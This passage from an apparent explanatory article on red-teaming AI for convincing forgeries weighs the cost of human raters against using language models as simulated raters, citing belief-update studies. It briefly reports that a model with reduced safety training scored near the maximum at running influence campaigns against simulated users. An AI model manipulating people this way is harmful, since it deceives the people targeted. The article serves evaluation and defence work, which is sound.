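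Human ratings are also expensive. If the testers select 30 outputs from each of the eight cells and have 20 people rate each one, at three minutes per rating, the work takes 240 hours. At £12 an hour, that costs £2,880, not counting the comparison group and the genuine emails. Recruiting the raters may be harder than paying them. If each person rates only five forgeries, to avoid arousing suspicion, the test needs 960 raters. Repeating it for every new model and language would soon be impractical.

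### Can language models replace the raters?

A language model could rate thousands of outputs in an hour, but the evidence is mixed on whether it would predict people's beliefs. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on subjects such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each subject. They then had six language models predict each person's answers from a description of that person.

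When the researchers supplied a person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction. Their individual predictions were still wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting views as well, all six failed. The models also changed their simulated views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A test that relied on these models might therefore miss the few raters a forgery completely convinces.

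The models were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find most convincing. People disagreed a good deal with one another, which limits how well any model could have done. The result still matters for red-teaming, because testers want to know which fabrications are most convincing.

By contrast, GPT-5.1's judgments about which disaster rumours were believable closely matched those of Yao and colleagues' annotators. But it only had to sort rumours into two broad classes, while Pohl and colleagues' models had to predict individual reactions to similar comments. A model may therefore be able to distinguish a believable story about padded expenses from an absurd one about a thieving pigeon, but not to predict which of three plausible emails would persuade a trustee.

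Other research supports this. *Persuasion at Play* (2025) reports that simulated demographic groups responded to misinformation with trends similar to those of real people, but advises caution about drawing conclusions from large simulations. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), simulated answers correlated moderately with human ones but greatly overstated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. A simulated trustee who believes the email might likewise be too likely to act on it.

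Anthropic ran into the same problem in its own tests. A version of its model with reduced safety training scored close to the maximum at running influence campaigns against simulated users. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because success with simulated users doesn't show that the campaigns would work on real people.

Language models can still reduce the cost of testing by recording whether a system complied, discarding outputs that nobody would believe and helping choose which ones people should rate. Before relying on a model for anything more, testers should give it starting beliefs measured from real people and compare its ratings with human ones for each language and type of dispute. They should repeat the comparison when they change models, because Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models did not always predict people better.
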